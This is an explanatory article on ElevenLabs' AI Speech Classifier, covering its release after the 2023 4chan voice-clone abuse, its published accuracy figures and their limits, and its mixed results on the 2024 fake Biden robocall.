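# The ElevenLabs AI Speech Classifier: Origin, Accuracy and Use

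## Why did ElevenLabs release a detector for its own voices?

The *AI Speech Classifier* is a free web tool from ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic speech. Visitors can upload an audio clip without logging in and get the probability that ElevenLabs' own technology generated it. ElevenLabs released the tool in June 2023, five months after users of the internet forum 4chan shared fake celebrity voices with links to the company's software.

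Two childhood friends from Poland, Mati Staniszewski and Piotr Dabkowski, founded ElevenLabs in 2022. Its basic product is text-to-speech software, which turns written text into spoken audio. It also offers voice cloning, which uses recordings of a particular person to make a synthetic voice that sounds like them. In early 2023, cloning a voice required about a minute of clean speech. The user then typed in text, and the software read it out in the cloned voice.

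The classifier is a first-party detector, a tool that a company offers for detecting the output of its own models. A general detector is meant to recognise synthetic speech from any generator. Tuquero (2024), in *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing*, tried two general detectors for the fact-checking site PolitiFact: AI or Not, and the University at Buffalo's DeepFake-O-Meter. If someone cloned a politician's voice with a rival company's software, a low score from ElevenLabs' classifier would be correct even though the clip was fake.

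### The clips of January 2023

ElevenLabs announced a test version of its platform, along with $2 million of early funding, on 23 January 2023, according to Harrison Dupré's *Startup Shocked When 4Chan Immediately Abuses Its Voice-Cloning AI*. Anyone could use the cloning tool anonymously and for free. By 29 January, 4chan users were posting clips that imitated famous people. Some were harmless jokes, but Joseph Cox, a reporter for Vice's technology site Motherboard, described one in which a voice like the actor Emma Watson's read a passage of *Mein Kampf*. In another, a voice like the commentator Ben Shapiro's made racist remarks about the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Cox also described clips that sounded like the podcaster Joe Rogan.

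On Monday 30 January, ElevenLabs (2023) posted a Twitter thread that began "Crazy weekend" and thanked people for trying its software. The company said it was seeing "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases" and asked for ideas. It did not identify any cases or mention 4chan. Cox's report, which quotes the thread, gives examples of the misuse.

Most headlines suggested more certainty than the evidence supported about how many of the clips came from ElevenLabs' software. Cox's evidence was circumstantial. One 4chan post with a large batch of the clips also linked to the ElevenLabs test version, and Cox wrote only that the software "may have been used". Engadget's *A new AI voice tool is already being abused* (2023) was also cautious about whether all the clips came from it. Other reporters found more evidence of a connection. *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum*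 (2023), from the news agency AFP, reported that many of the posts mentioned the company and that some users claimed it had already banned them. For The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023), reporters saw guides on 4chan to using the software, finding sample audio and getting round the limits on free use. They also cloned President Biden's voice and had it announce an invasion of Russia, which proved that the software could produce such clips and that nothing prevented it, but not where any particular clip on 4chan had come from.

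In a second thread soon afterwards, ElevenLabs blamed the malicious content on "free anonymous accounts", PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes* reported. The company could hardly have known that without matching at least some clips to accounts, though it still identified none of them in public. It had said from the start that it could trace any generated clip back to a user. So at the beginning of February ElevenLabs could check a suspect recording against its own records, while reporters had to rely on links and forum gossip. A public detector would give outsiders part of this ability by letting them check whether a clip was ElevenLabs audio, though not whose account had made it.

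### What the company proposed and what it did

In its first thread, ElevenLabs suggested three ways to restrict access to its cloning tool. It could require payment details or full identity documents, ask users to show their right to a voice by recording a set text in it, or withdraw the self-service tool, Voice Lab, and have staff check every request by hand. ElevenLabs announced its decisions in a second thread, which The Verge reported on 1 February.

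| Measure | What ElevenLabs did | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details or full ID before cloning | Proposed both, then restricted cloning to paid plans | Before misuse |
| A recording of a set text in the voice | Proposed it, with no commitment | Before misuse |
| Manual check of each cloning request | Proposed it, then kept self-service cloning for paying users | Before misuse |
| Tracing a clip to an account | Said it had always been able to | After misuse |
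| Bans for harmful content | Adopted them | After misuse, though a ban can hinder a repeat |
| A public detection tool | Promised it for the following week, released it in June | After misuse |

Only one measure in the February package, the requirement for payment details, made it harder for a new user to clone someone's voice without permission. In a passage quoted by TweakTown, ElevenLabs wrote that payment details "won't always prevent abuse" but make users less anonymous and force them to think twice. Free users could still use text-to-speech with ready-made voices. Of the company's three ideas, Harrison Dupré had judged manual checking the safest and, at least in the short term, the least lucrative. A detector, by contrast, puts no obstacle in front of customers, but it does nothing until a suspicious clip is already in circulation.

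Before the tool existed, Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that tracing a clip to its creator would not undo the harm: "The damage is done." He gave the example of a fake recording of a chief executive announcing poor profits, which could move a share price before anyone checked it. The same objection applies to a detector, unless someone runs the check early enough to slow the clip's spread. In the same article, *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy*, Lajka (2023) also reported that the agency's staff had used a free online model to make clips that sounded like the actors Daniel Craig and Jennifer Lawrence in a few minutes. This is a problem for the payment rule, because someone put off by ElevenLabs' paywall could use another tool, and a detector for ElevenLabs audio would not identify the result.

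### The release in June

ElevenLabs released the detection tool more than four months after the week it had promised. The tool was public by 20 June 2023, but the sources differ on the exact date. Tuquero's source list dates the company's launch post to 15 June, and that post has the tool coming out "today". The press release from ElevenLabs (2023) is dated 20 June and also presents the classifier as that day's news. *The AI voice-generating platform that shocked the world is getting an update* (2023), an article that the site Hi-Network carried on 20 June, refers to a previous post announcing the tool, so the company most likely published the blog post on the 15th and the press announcement five days later.

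ElevenLabs's press release of 20 June mainly announced a $19 million funding round, co-led by the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The company claimed more than a million registered users, who had generated over ten years' worth of audio, and announced an editing tool for audiobooks and other long recordings. Near the end of the release, it introduced the classifier, which was available to the public as a web page and to selected partners as an API (a connection through which other software can use the tool). Tech.eu (2023) mentioned the company's link to the 4chan story in its coverage of the investment. With that history and new investors, ElevenLabs had good reason to show a safeguard. This is an inference from the timing, however, and the company had promised a detector before it announced the funding.

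In its launch post, ElevenLabs presented the classifier as a defence against misinformation, saying it would help people find out where a recording came from. The company wanted more transparency about AI-generated content and said it was starting with its own, while "a plethora" of material from other commercial and open-source models remained undetected. It invited other developers to join, asked people to report suspected cases, and hoped to extend the classifier to other companies' output later. It also offered the technology to businesses and institutions that wanted stronger safeguards.

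### Was it the first of its kind?

ElevenLabs called the classifier the "first proprietary mechanism of its kind in the audio space" in its launch post, and the first product of its kind in generative audio in its press release. The claim to be first depends mostly on the word "proprietary", which is missing from the press release version.

An open-source project released a detector for its own voices about a year before ElevenLabs did. The project was Tortoise, a voice-cloning program that the engineer James Betker built on home hardware. *TorToiSe* (2022), the program's documentation, lists a version from May 2022 and describes a classifier that estimates how likely it is that a clip came from Tortoise. Anyone could download it and run it with a single command. Betker reported 100% accuracy on the sample clips supplied with the program, which is a weak test, and advised treating the result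 as a "strong signal" because false alarms were possible. He also gave the classifier as one of his reasons for thinking it acceptable to release Tortoise. In its launch post, ElevenLabs contrasted its own safeguards with those "often lacking in open source models", although Tortoise already had a classifier of this kind.

Researchers at large companies had built such classifiers too. Google's *AudioLM* (2022) included one that recognised the model's own speech with 98.6% accuracy, on a test set with equal numbers of real and generated clips. The closest parallel in time was the classifier for Voicebox, a speech model Meta unveiled within days of ElevenLabs' release. Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023), in *Voicebox*, trained a small neural network to separate real speech from Voicebox speech, and it made no errors when the real recordings were unprocessed. They suspected that the network was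 picking up traces of the vocoder, the component that turns a model's output into a sound wave. When they passed the real recordings through a vocoder as well, accuracy dropped to about 91% where Voicebox had generated most of a clip, and to about 70% where it had generated roughly a third. Meta withheld Voicebox from the public for fear of abuse, as VentureBeat noted. It presented the classifier as evidence in a research paper and gave the public no page for uploading clips.

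Resemble AI, a competitor in voice cloning, announced a watermark on 31 January 2023, the day after the "Crazy weekend" thread. Its software adds an inaudible signal to audio as it generates it, and a matching detector can find the signal later. Resemble AI's *Introducing Neural Speech AI Watermarker* (2023) gives the purpose as verifying whether Resemble had generated a clip. ElevenLabs' classifier does the same for ElevenLabs audio, but it needs no added signal because it looks for traces that the generator leaves unintentionally. Resemble already required a recording of consent in the voice a customer wanted to clone, much like the set-text check that ElevenLabs had only suggested.

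So ElevenLabs may well have been the first commercial voice company to put up a web page where anyone could check a clip for the company's own unwatermarked audio. The page was useful to people who would never use a command line. The press release's broader claim is wrong, because Tortoise had offered a public detector for its own voices a year earlier.

### Reception

Most of the launch coverage accepted the company's account. Biometric Update's *Generative speech firm ElevenLabs raises $19M, launches tool to snuff out deepfakes* and The Decoder's *ElevenLabs raises $19 million and launches tool to prevent AI audio fraud* repeated its accuracy figures (over 99% for unmodified clips, over 90% after some kinds of processing) without reporting any test of them. Biometric Update changed the first figure to "up to 99 per cent", turning a minimum into a maximum. Both headlines overstated what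 the tool could do, since it could not prevent fakes and did not cover most of the world's voice generators.

Techzine's *ElevenLabs takes small step toward combating audio deep fakes* was less enthusiastic, pointing out that the classifier neither stops anyone from making a deceptive clip nor covers other companies' audio. Yet it described the tool as a way to check the "authenticity" of a spoken message, which a first-party detector cannot establish. The Hi-Network article was blunter, saying the tool might clear up confusion after the first harm was done.

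The most pointed doubt came from the trade site Voicebot. Its article *Generative AI Speech Startup ElevenLabs Raises $19M and Releases Deepfake Voice Detector* described the classifier, along with work by Meta and Resemble, as part of a trend among developers, but predicted that a "voluntary API" would not necessarily appease people worried about identity theft, let alone resolve voice actors' complaints. A website that hosted a cloned voice did not have to run the check, and the person whose voice was cloned would first have to learn that the clip existed. Even if the clip received a high score, it would already be in circulation, and that person would still have to report it to the company whose software had made it.

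## How does the classifier work, and how accurate is it?

After an upload, the classifier's web page shows the probability as a "match score", such as 98% in ElevenLabs' example. The result can also include a short verbal label. PolitiFact got a score of 2% and the label "very unlikely" for the fake Biden robocall. After a positive result, visitors can browse the closest matching voices in the company's library. A match means only that the voices are similar, because a customer's private clone of someone's voice may not be in the library.

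The tool uses only the first minute of a file. If someone spliced a cloned sentence into the fourth minute of a genuine interview, the visitor would have to cut out the suspicious stretch and upload that instead. A splice within the first minute could also be hard to identify because, according to ElevenLabs' page, the tool gives one score for the whole sample. DW Innovation's *Synthetic Audio Detectors Put to the Test*, by a team at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, describes this weakness in a general detector from the company Hiya. Hiya's overall percentage did not reflect partly synthetic clips and could contradict Hiya's graph of suspicious passages. ElevenLabs' page describes no such graph.

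Visitors also have to decide how high a score must be to count as a detection. NPR's *Using AI to detect AI-generated deepfakes can work for audio* (2024) showed how much this choice matters with a different tool, AI Voice Detector. NPR submitted 84 short clips, about half of them real radio reports and the rest clones of the same reporters speaking the same words. The tool's chief executive told NPR that a score of 60% or more meant AI, and by that rule the tool got 20 clips wrong. The company then changed the rule so that scores between 20% and 80% counted as inconclusive. Most of the scores stayed the same, but the tool now had 5 wrong answers and 32 inconclusive ones. ElevenLabs gives no cut-off with its accuracy figures, so someone whose clip scores 70% cannot tell whether the company would count that as a detection.

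### What the tool looks for

In its launch post, ElevenLabs wrote that its audio has "certain detectable characteristics" and that an algorithm scans for them. Its documentation page, *Audio detector*, adds that the classifier "uses machine learning to analyze audio characteristics", which means that it was trained on examples to recognise the company's speech. In an account of a conference panel, ElevenLabs called classifiers of this kind "probabilistic models" and "not a panacea". ElevenLabs does not specify the characteristics, the model's design or the training recordings in any of these pages. Some secrecy makes sense, because a forger who knew which characteristics the classifier detects could try to remove them.

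In July 2023, a month after the launch, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published a worked example of such a detector in *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (Barrington, Barua and colleagues, 2023). They built three versions, none of which is ElevenLabs' disclosed design. Their main material was 13,100 recordings of one woman reading from non-fiction books. They cloned her voice with ElevenLabs' software and had the clone read the same sentences, so that neither the words nor the speaker would reveal which clips were fake. They then turned each clip into a short list of numbers, called features, and trained a simple statistical model on clips labelled real or synthetic. They tested the model on a fifth of the clips, which they had held back from training.

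The three versions use different features. Perceptual features are those a person could notice by listening or by looking at the sound wave. In a comparison across many speakers, pauses averaged about 27% of a real clip and about 14% of an ElevenLabs clip, and the synthetic speech was louder on average. Spectral features describe the mix of frequencies in a clip and how it changes. Standard software produced 6,373 of these measurements, and the team kept 20. For the learned features, the team used TitaNet, a neural network that Nvidia had trained to tell speakers apart. TitaNet reduces a clip to 192 numbers, and nobody chose what each number should represent.

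Barrington and colleagues reported an equal error rate for each version. This is the error rate when a detector is set so that the share of fakes it labels real equals the share of real speech it labels fake. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows their results for the ElevenLabs clone with the more flexible of two statistical models.

| Features | Numbers per clip | Equal error rate, clean clips | Equal error rate, with noise and compression in the mix |
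|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | 6 | 18.6% | 30.1% |
| Spectral | 20 | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| Learned | 192 | 0.0% | 4.1% |

Pauses and loudness are easy to explain to a journalist or a court, but detectors that rely on them miss too much AI-generated speech. Nobody can put the features that work best into words, which may be one reason a company would describe its detector so vaguely.

ElevenLabs' tool must distinguish ElevenLabs speech from other companies' synthetic speech, a task known as source attribution, as well as from real speech. The Berkeley team also tested source attribution, adding clips from Uberduck, another commercial voice generator, and from WaveFake, a research collection made with seven vocoders. With learned features, their best model identified the correct source for 98.8% of the synthetic clips and recognised 97.3% of the real ones. When the team added noise and compression,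 those figures fell to 89.8% and 83.1%. One generator's speech therefore carries traces that another's lacks, at least among sources in the detector's training data. A model of this type assigns every clip to one of its known categories, so it will misclassify speech from a generator that was not in its training data.

### The launch figures and an outside test

At launch, ElevenLabs reported accuracy of over 99% for unmodified audio and over 90% for clips that had gone through a codec (software that compresses sound for storage or sending) or had reverb added. The company warned that more post-processing would reduce accuracy further and that extra audio tracks would affect the result, but gave no numbers for either. Many fakes circulate in these conditions. A clip on social media has usually been compressed more than once, and a forger can easily add music or street noise under a voice.

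Barrington and colleagues ran the only outside test from the classifier's first weeks that reported a score. They randomly selected 50 real clips and 50 ElevenLabs clips, added noise to all of them and compressed them to varying degrees. The classifier identified all 100 correctly. The team's own best detector averaged 95.8% on audio altered in the same way.

A perfect score on so few clips doesn't rule out a fair number of errors. A classifier that missed 6% of such clips would still catch all 50 about one time in twenty. By the usual 95% standard, then, the true miss rate could be as high as roughly 6%, and so could the rate of false alarms on real speech. The result is consistent with the company's claim of over 90% accuracy for processed audio, but the test was too small to confirm 99% accuracy for any type of audio.

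The noise was also often mild. The team set its level at random, from 10 to 80 decibels below the speech, so in about half the clips it would have been at least 45 decibels quieter than the voice and hard to hear. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that loud noise, 10 decibels below the speech, raised a general detector's equal error rate from 0.83% to 16.24%. After they trained the detector on noisy recordings too, the rate at that noise level was 2.55%. How well ElevenLabs' classifier handles noisy clips therefore depends heavily on its training data, which the company has not published.

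The Berkeley paper also reports that the classifier "mis-classifies" audio from Uberduck and WaveFake, without giving a count. This most likely means that the classifier gave those clips low scores, because the paper was contrasting it with the researchers' own detector, which can recognise fakes from several generators. Low scores are correct for a tool meant to detect only its maker's audio, although NPR reported that ElevenLabs' website had at one time claimed that the tool covered other providers too. The wording could also mean that the classifier mistook the clips for ElevenLabs audio, which would be a serious fault.

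### Precision, recall and the base rate

ElevenLabs later replaced its accuracy claim with two more informative figures. On a safety page for the 2024 election year, the company reported that the classifier had 99% precision and 80% recall on unmodified samples. Precision is the share of flagged clips that really came from ElevenLabs. Recall is the share of ElevenLabs clips that the classifier flags, so by the company's own figures it misses one in five even when they are unmodified. Both figures were still in the company's documentation in June 2026 and in a newer version that November.

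That is hard to reconcile with the launch claim. A tool with 80% recall can reach 99% accuracy only if ElevenLabs clips make up less than 5% of the test, because with a larger share the missed clips alone would bring accuracy below 99%. Perhaps the company tested on such a mix in 2023. It may also have raised the cut-off since then, which would reduce false alarms but miss more clips, or its newer voices may be harder to recognise. ElevenLabs does not explain the change, and it gives no precision or recall for modified audio.

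Suppose the company measured its figures on 1,000 ElevenLabs clips and 1,000 other clips. With 80% recall, the tool catches 800 of the ElevenLabs clips and misses 200. With 99% precision, those 800 make up 99% of everything it flags, so it also wrongly flags about 8 of the other clips. It gets about 1,792 of the 2,000 clips right, an accuracy of about 90%.

Now suppose someone runs the same tool over 10,000 clips, of which only 100 come from ElevenLabs, a base rate of 1 in 100. The tool catches 80 of the 100. Its false alarm rate is still about 8 in 1,000, so it also wrongly flags about 80 of the other 9,900 clips.

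| | Equal mix | 1 clip in 100 from ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs clips | 1,000 | 100 |
| Other clips | 1,000 | 9,900 |
| Correctly flagged | 800 | 80 |
| Missed | 200 | 20 |
| Wrongly flagged | about 8 | about 80 |
| Precision | 99% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 99% |

Half of the flags in the second case are wrong, even though the tool is the same. Its accuracy still rises to 99% because most of the clips are not from ElevenLabs and are easy to classify. A tool that labeled every clip "not ElevenLabs" would also score 99% here. The accuracy figure from the launch is therefore not very informative without the mix of clips used to measure it.

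The equal mix is an assumption, because ElevenLabs does not publish its test set, and the answer depends heavily on the mix. If ElevenLabs clips had made up only a tenth of the test, 99% precision would imply a false alarm rate of about 1 in 1,000, and about 90% of the flags in the second case would be right. False alarms may also be rarer on recordings of real people than on speech from a rival's generator, and the company does not say which it used for the other clips.

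On a platform that screens every upload, the share of ElevenLabs clips is likely to be close to the 1-in-100 case, or well below it. A flag is more reliable for a fact-checker with a single suspicious clip, because people usually send in recordings that someone already doubts. If the clip is as likely to be from ElevenLabs as not, as in the equal mix, a flag is right 99 times in 100. A low score is much weaker evidence. In the same example, 200 of the 1,192 unflagged clips are from ElevenLabs, so about one in six negative results is wrong. These figures apply only to unmodified audio. DW Innovation advises journalists to get the original file or the first high-quality upload, because sharing and editing weaken the traces that detectors rely on.

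### Newer voice models

In August 2025, the classifier's page carried a warning from ElevenLabs that the tool "does not reliably classify" audio from Eleven v3, the company's newer speech model. ElevenLabs asked visitors to report worrying content instead.

This is a common problem for detectors that learn from examples. They pick up the traces of the generators in their training set, and a new generator can leave different ones. Hong and colleagues tested this with a strong general detector trained on Mandarin speech from three voice-cloning systems. On new speakers but the same three systems, its equal error rate was 0.83%. On 326 clips that included speech from eight newer systems, it was 24.84%. Switching to English raised the error rate much less, to 3.48% and 4.59% on two standard test sets. The detector had apparently learned narrow cues left by vocoders, as Meta's researchers suspected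 of their Voicebox classifier, and some of the newer systems did not produce those cues. The set of 326 clips is small, so the exact figure is uncertain, but existing detectors also did notably worse on more recent text-to-speech systems in *AUDETER* (2025), a large collection of synthetic speech.

Retraining helps detectors catch more AI speech, but it sometimes also increases false positives. In NPR's test, the general detector AI or Not at first missed most of the cloned clips. Once its makers learned which company's software NPR had used, they released an updated model that caught most of the clips but also mistook more real voices for AI. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) describes two problems that help explain this. The first, coverage, is that no training set includes every generator and recording condition. The second, overlap, is that as synthetic speech improves,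 some of it becomes statistically indistinguishable from real speech, which more training data cannot fix.

ElevenLabs can train its classifier to cover its new models more easily than the maker of a general detector can, because it owns the models and can generate as many training clips as it likes before release. It still posted a warning about v3, which suggests that retraining was harder than it sounds or that the company had other priorities. ElevenLabs has not said which. By 2026 it was moving to watermarks, and its documentation now calls the classifier a "legacy tool".

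The warning about v3 was gone from the tool's page by mid-November 2026, but its removal does not show that the problem was solved. The page gives no accuracy figures for any model, and in a help article that was online in August 2026, ElevenLabs states that the classifier "only works with content generated by older ElevenLabs TTS models" (text-to-speech). The article does not list the older models, but v3 is unlikely to be among them, given the 2025 warning.

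Eleven v4 came out on 28 September 2026, after that article. *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) describes it as "built on an entirely new architecture", with better control of pacing and emotion and cleaner sound. Such a change tends to defeat detectors trained on earlier models, and ElevenLabs has published no precision or recall for v4. Until the company does so or someone outside it runs a test, a low score is very weak evidence that a clip did not come from v3 or v4. The gap is partly permanent for v3 because audio from before June 2026 carries no watermark that could make up for it, according to ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*

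## What did the classifier show about the fake Biden robocall?

In January 2024 the classifier put the likelihood that the fake Biden robocall was made with ElevenLabs at 2% for a copy from the New Hampshire Attorney General's office and 84% for a cleaned-up version. The man who made the robocall later said he had used ElevenLabs, so the low score was wrong.

The calls went out on Sunday 21 January, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary. A clone of President Biden's voice dismissed Republican tactics as "malarkey", one of his favourite words, and asked Democrats to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and hired a company to make the calls. The company had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 that evening, according to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telephone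 services. The caller ID showed a number linked to a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was running a campaign for Biden.

### Four checks with the same tool

Reporters at Bloomberg News got a copy of the call from the Attorney General's office on 22 January and tried to work out which software had made it. In *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs*, Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) reported that the classifier gave this copy a 2% likelihood of being ElevenLabs audio. Other tools identified the voice as fake but could not determine which software generated it.

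Pindrop, which sells voice-fraud detection software, then gave Bloomberg a version of the recording its researchers had cleaned. The classifier scored this file at 84%, the same figure Pindrop published. Siwei Lyu, a media forensics specialist at the University at Buffalo, also ran a copy through the classifier and concluded that ElevenLabs' software had probably made it. Lyu told Bloomberg that the classifier was one of the first tools he tried on a suspected fake, because so many people used ElevenLabs. The article doesn't give his score or the source of his copy.

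In March, PolitiFact got its own copy of the robocall from the Attorney General's office, and the classifier again gave it a score of 2%. Because both files came from the same office, the second result adds little evidence about the voice. It does show that the first result was not a temporary error, and that after seven weeks of publicity the classifier still missed this copy of the best-known fake made with ElevenLabs' software.

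### How Pindrop identified the source

Pindrop used ElevenLabs' classifier only as a final check on its own analysis. In *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*, the company's chief executive, Balasubramaniyan (2024), described how it examined a 39-second clip of the call.

Pindrop's software removed everything that was not speech, such as silence, noise and music. It then reduced the audio to 8,000 measurements of the sound wave per second (8 kHz), which can hold only frequencies below 4 kHz, roughly the range of a traditional phone line. Pindrop wanted to judge the clip under phone conditions and limit the influence of higher frequencies.

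The software split the clip into 155 segments of 250 milliseconds each. A neural network turned the patterns of frequency and timing into what Pindrop calls a "fakeprint", a list of numbers that preserves the differences between machine and human speech. The software gave each segment a "liveness" score from 0 (synthetic) to 1 (authentic). After the first two seconds, the score dropped below 0.3, Pindrop's threshold, and stayed there until the end of the call.

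That established that the voice was synthetic. To identify the generator, Pindrop compared the fakeprints with those of 122 text-to-speech systems. It reported a 99% likelihood that the source was "ElevenLabs or a TTS system using similar components". Speech generators that share parts, such as a vocoder, may leave similar traces.

The 84% score from ElevenLabs' classifier made the attribution more plausible, but it was not fully independent confirmation, because both tools analysed the same recording and may have picked up the same traces.

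### Evidence from outside Pindrop

Pindrop had a commercial reason to publicise a success, and its post ends by inviting readers to contact the company. In a report on the findings, NBC New York called Pindrop a "rival artificial intelligence firm". ElevenLabs did not answer the station's questions.

Hany Farid's team at Berkeley checked the call independently. Farid (2024) wrote in *Deepfakes & Elections*, an online list of election fakes, that the team's models had classified the audio as AI-generated "with high confidence". He thought the voice was fairly low quality and that its rhythm showed it was fake. The entry does not name a generator, so it supports Pindrop's finding that the voice was synthetic but not the link to ElevenLabs.

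The best evidence for that link came in February, when Paul Carpenter, a street magician from New Orleans, told NBC News that he had made the clip for Kramer. Carpenter showed NBC how he had done it with ElevenLabs, according to the Washington Examiner's *New Orleans magician claims rival Democratic campaign asked him to make fake*. He said the job cost him $1 and took less than 20 minutes, and that Kramer paid him $150. He told CNN it took "five minutes, ten tops". Tolan, de Puy Kamp and Lah also saw text messages and payment records that supported his story, as they report in *How a magician who has never voted found himself at the center*.

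Those records concern the commission, and the evidence for which software was used is mainly Carpenter's word and his demonstration. The FCC's order also names ElevenLabs, but it cites Pindrop's post and NBC's interview for that point, so it adds no new evidence. Still, the attribution is solid because Carpenter had no obvious reason to name the wrong company, his account agrees with Pindrop's earlier analysis, and ElevenLabs reportedly suspended an account over the clip.

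### Why did one copy score 2% and another 84%?

Tuquero said it was unclear why PolitiFact got a low score. No published test compares the two files under controlled conditions, so any explanation is an inference.

The phone call may well have affected the classifier's result. Carpenter emailed Kramer an audio file, and the calling company played it to voters over the telephone network. Investigators and reporters at first had only recordings of those calls. By then the sound had passed through at least one codec and lost its higher frequencies, and the recording device could have added noise and further compression. Pindrop found the strongest traces of synthetic speech in phrases rich in fricatives, hissing sounds such as "f" and "s". Much of the energy in an "s" lies above 4 kHz, beyond the range of a traditional phone line.

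Experiments with other detectors show how harmful this can be. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) trained a simple detector on clean speech, using 36 measurements per clip. When they tested it on a collection that included phone and internet-call audio, its equal error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5%. Some of that increase came from voice generators missing from the training data. But the error rate also varied by 13.1 percentage points across the seven transmission conditions, one of which had no compression. The detector was also unstable on traditional phone audio.

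A clip can lose the traces of AI generation and still sound good. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) reports that compression made detectors significantly worse even when listeners would have noticed little damage. A voter's recording of the robocall could therefore sound clear and still be nearly useless to a detector.

Detectors can be trained to handle phone audio, however. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Audio Deepfake Detection Robustness in Real-world Communication Scenarios*, passed real and fake speech through six codecs used for mobile and internet calls. Compression alone raised the equal error rates of three existing detectors by about 5 percentage points on average. After retraining on audio from simulated calls, the detectors performed consistently across all the call conditions. The ElevenLabs classifier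 may have given the robocall a low score because the company had not trained it on enough phone audio.

Damage from the phone line cannot be the whole explanation, because Pindrop's cleaned version had been through a phone call too. Cleaning a recording does not restore the frequencies that the phone network removed, or lost metadata (information stored with the sound, such as the file's date or the program that created it). Balasubramaniyan told Bloomberg that missing metadata was one reason the call was hard to analyse. But the cleaned file scored 84% without the original metadata, and ElevenLabs says its tool analyses the audio itself.

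Noise is a more likely explanation, since cleaning can reduce it. Anatoly Kvitnitsky, the chief executive of AI or Not, told PolitiFact that the Attorney General's copy "had a lot of noise associated with it". Pindrop also removed silence, but this may not have changed much, because its 155 segments add up to 38.75 seconds of a 39-second clip. It could have removed more if the segments overlapped or if it measured the clip after removing the silence.

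The two files may also have come from different recordings of the call. Tuquero noted that PolitiFact did not know whether Pindrop had started from the same audio. Lyu's result makes different recordings more plausible, because he got a positive result and Bloomberg does not mention him cleaning his copy first. The calling company had also added a closing sentence that was not in the cloned voice. Because the classifier gives one score for a whole sample, a copy with that sentence might score slightly lower than one without it, but a single sentence is unlikely to account for a gap of 82 points.

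According to Murphy and colleagues, a moderator on ElevenLabs' support channel on the chat platform Discord offered a simpler explanation, indicating that the classifier could not detect the company's own audio unless it had the raw file. This is wrong as a strict rule, since Pindrop's file was far from raw and the classifier had caught all 50 ElevenLabs clips in the 2023 Berkeley test after the researchers added noise and compression. It was still more useful as practical advice than the launch claim of over 90% accuracy on audio that had gone through a codec, which could easily lead a reporter to trust the tool with a phone recording.

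Carpenter's original file could help settle the question. The Washington Examiner reported that NBC heard a complete, higher-quality version of the message. Someone could run the classifier on that file, on a recording of it played over a phone line, and on a cleaned copy of that recording. Comparing the three scores would show whether the phone line or the cleaning affected the result more. None of the reports on the robocall gives a score for the original.

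### How much do 84% and 2% prove?

The higher score of 84% is the probability that ElevenLabs' software made the call only if the tool is calibrated, meaning that about 84 of every 100 clips with this score come from ElevenLabs. The company's published figures for precision and recall do not establish this. The robocall results also suggest that the scores depend heavily on the condition of the recording, so calibration on clean clips might not hold for recordings like this one.

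How likely the clip is to be from ElevenLabs also depends on what an investigator knew beforehand. If the score is calibrated for a collection in which half the clips come from ElevenLabs, a score of 84 percent raises the odds from even to 5.25 to 1 (84 to 16). An investigator would therefore multiply their earlier odds by 5.25.

| Estimated chance of ElevenLabs before the check | Chance after a score of 84% |
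|---|---|
| 10% | 37% |
| 50% | 84% |
| 80% | 95% |

Lyu said ElevenLabs' software was very common, which is a reason for an investigator to start with a fairly high estimate of the probability that it produced the robocall. Pindrop's analysis is another reason, as long as the investigator allows for the overlap between that analysis and the classifier.

Pindrop's cleaning adds further uncertainty. It probably uncovered traces that noise had hidden, but processing can also leave its own traces. A good control would have been a genuine phone recording of Biden, cleaned in the same way. If that recording had also scored high, the 84% would have meant very little. Neither Pindrop's post nor Bloomberg's article reports such a control.

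Even a perfect match would identify only the software, not who typed the script, paid for it or arranged the calls. Investigators learned those things from emails, payment records and interviews.

The low score is even weaker evidence. In July 2024 a viral video claimed that a phone call from Biden to a campaign event for Kamala Harris was an ElevenLabs fake. The call was genuine. When fact-checkers at the German broadcaster DW ran it through the classifier, it scored 2% (DW, *Fact check*, 2024), the same as the fake robocall. The score alone could not have shown that the call was real, but DW had other evidence, including a longer recording in which Biden and Harris talked to each other.

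### What other detectors found

PolitiFact also ran the Attorney General's copy through three other free tools. The table also includes results from Clarity, a detection company whose software Bloomberg had used in January, and from Farid's team.

| Detector | Result for the robocall |
|---|---|
| AI or Not | "Likely human" |
| PlayHT | An error message at every attempt |
| DeepFake-O-Meter | 69.7% likely to be AI-generated |
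| Clarity | 80% likely to be fake |
| Farid's models | AI-generated, with high confidence |

AI or Not was wrong. DeepFake-O-Meter, which Lyu's laboratory developed, was the only one of PolitiFact's four tools to answer correctly, though its score of 69.7% left considerable doubt. V.S. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist at Northwestern University whose group had tested 14 available detectors, told PolitiFact that he could not recommend any of them.

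ElevenLabs' classifier is designed to detect only audio made with ElevenLabs' own software, and some of the confusion came from treating it as a general detector. Biometric Update's *Deepfake voice attacks are here to put detection to the real-world test* contrasted the classifier's low score with Clarity's 80% as if the two companies disagreed about whether the call was fake. Both results could have been correct if another company's software had made the clip. The classifier's mistake became clear only once there was separate evidence that the voice came from ElevenLabs.

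### The account and the legal outcome

A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that ElevenLabs learned of Pindrop's findings in the week of the primary, traced the clip to its creator and suspended that user's account. The company said publicly only that it could not comment on specific incidents, but Tolan and colleagues later wrote that it had confirmed deactivating the account. ElevenLabs had introduced a payment rule after the 4chan clips, but the rule did not stop Carpenter. Bloomberg could not establish whether the company had given any card details to the New Hampshire authorities.

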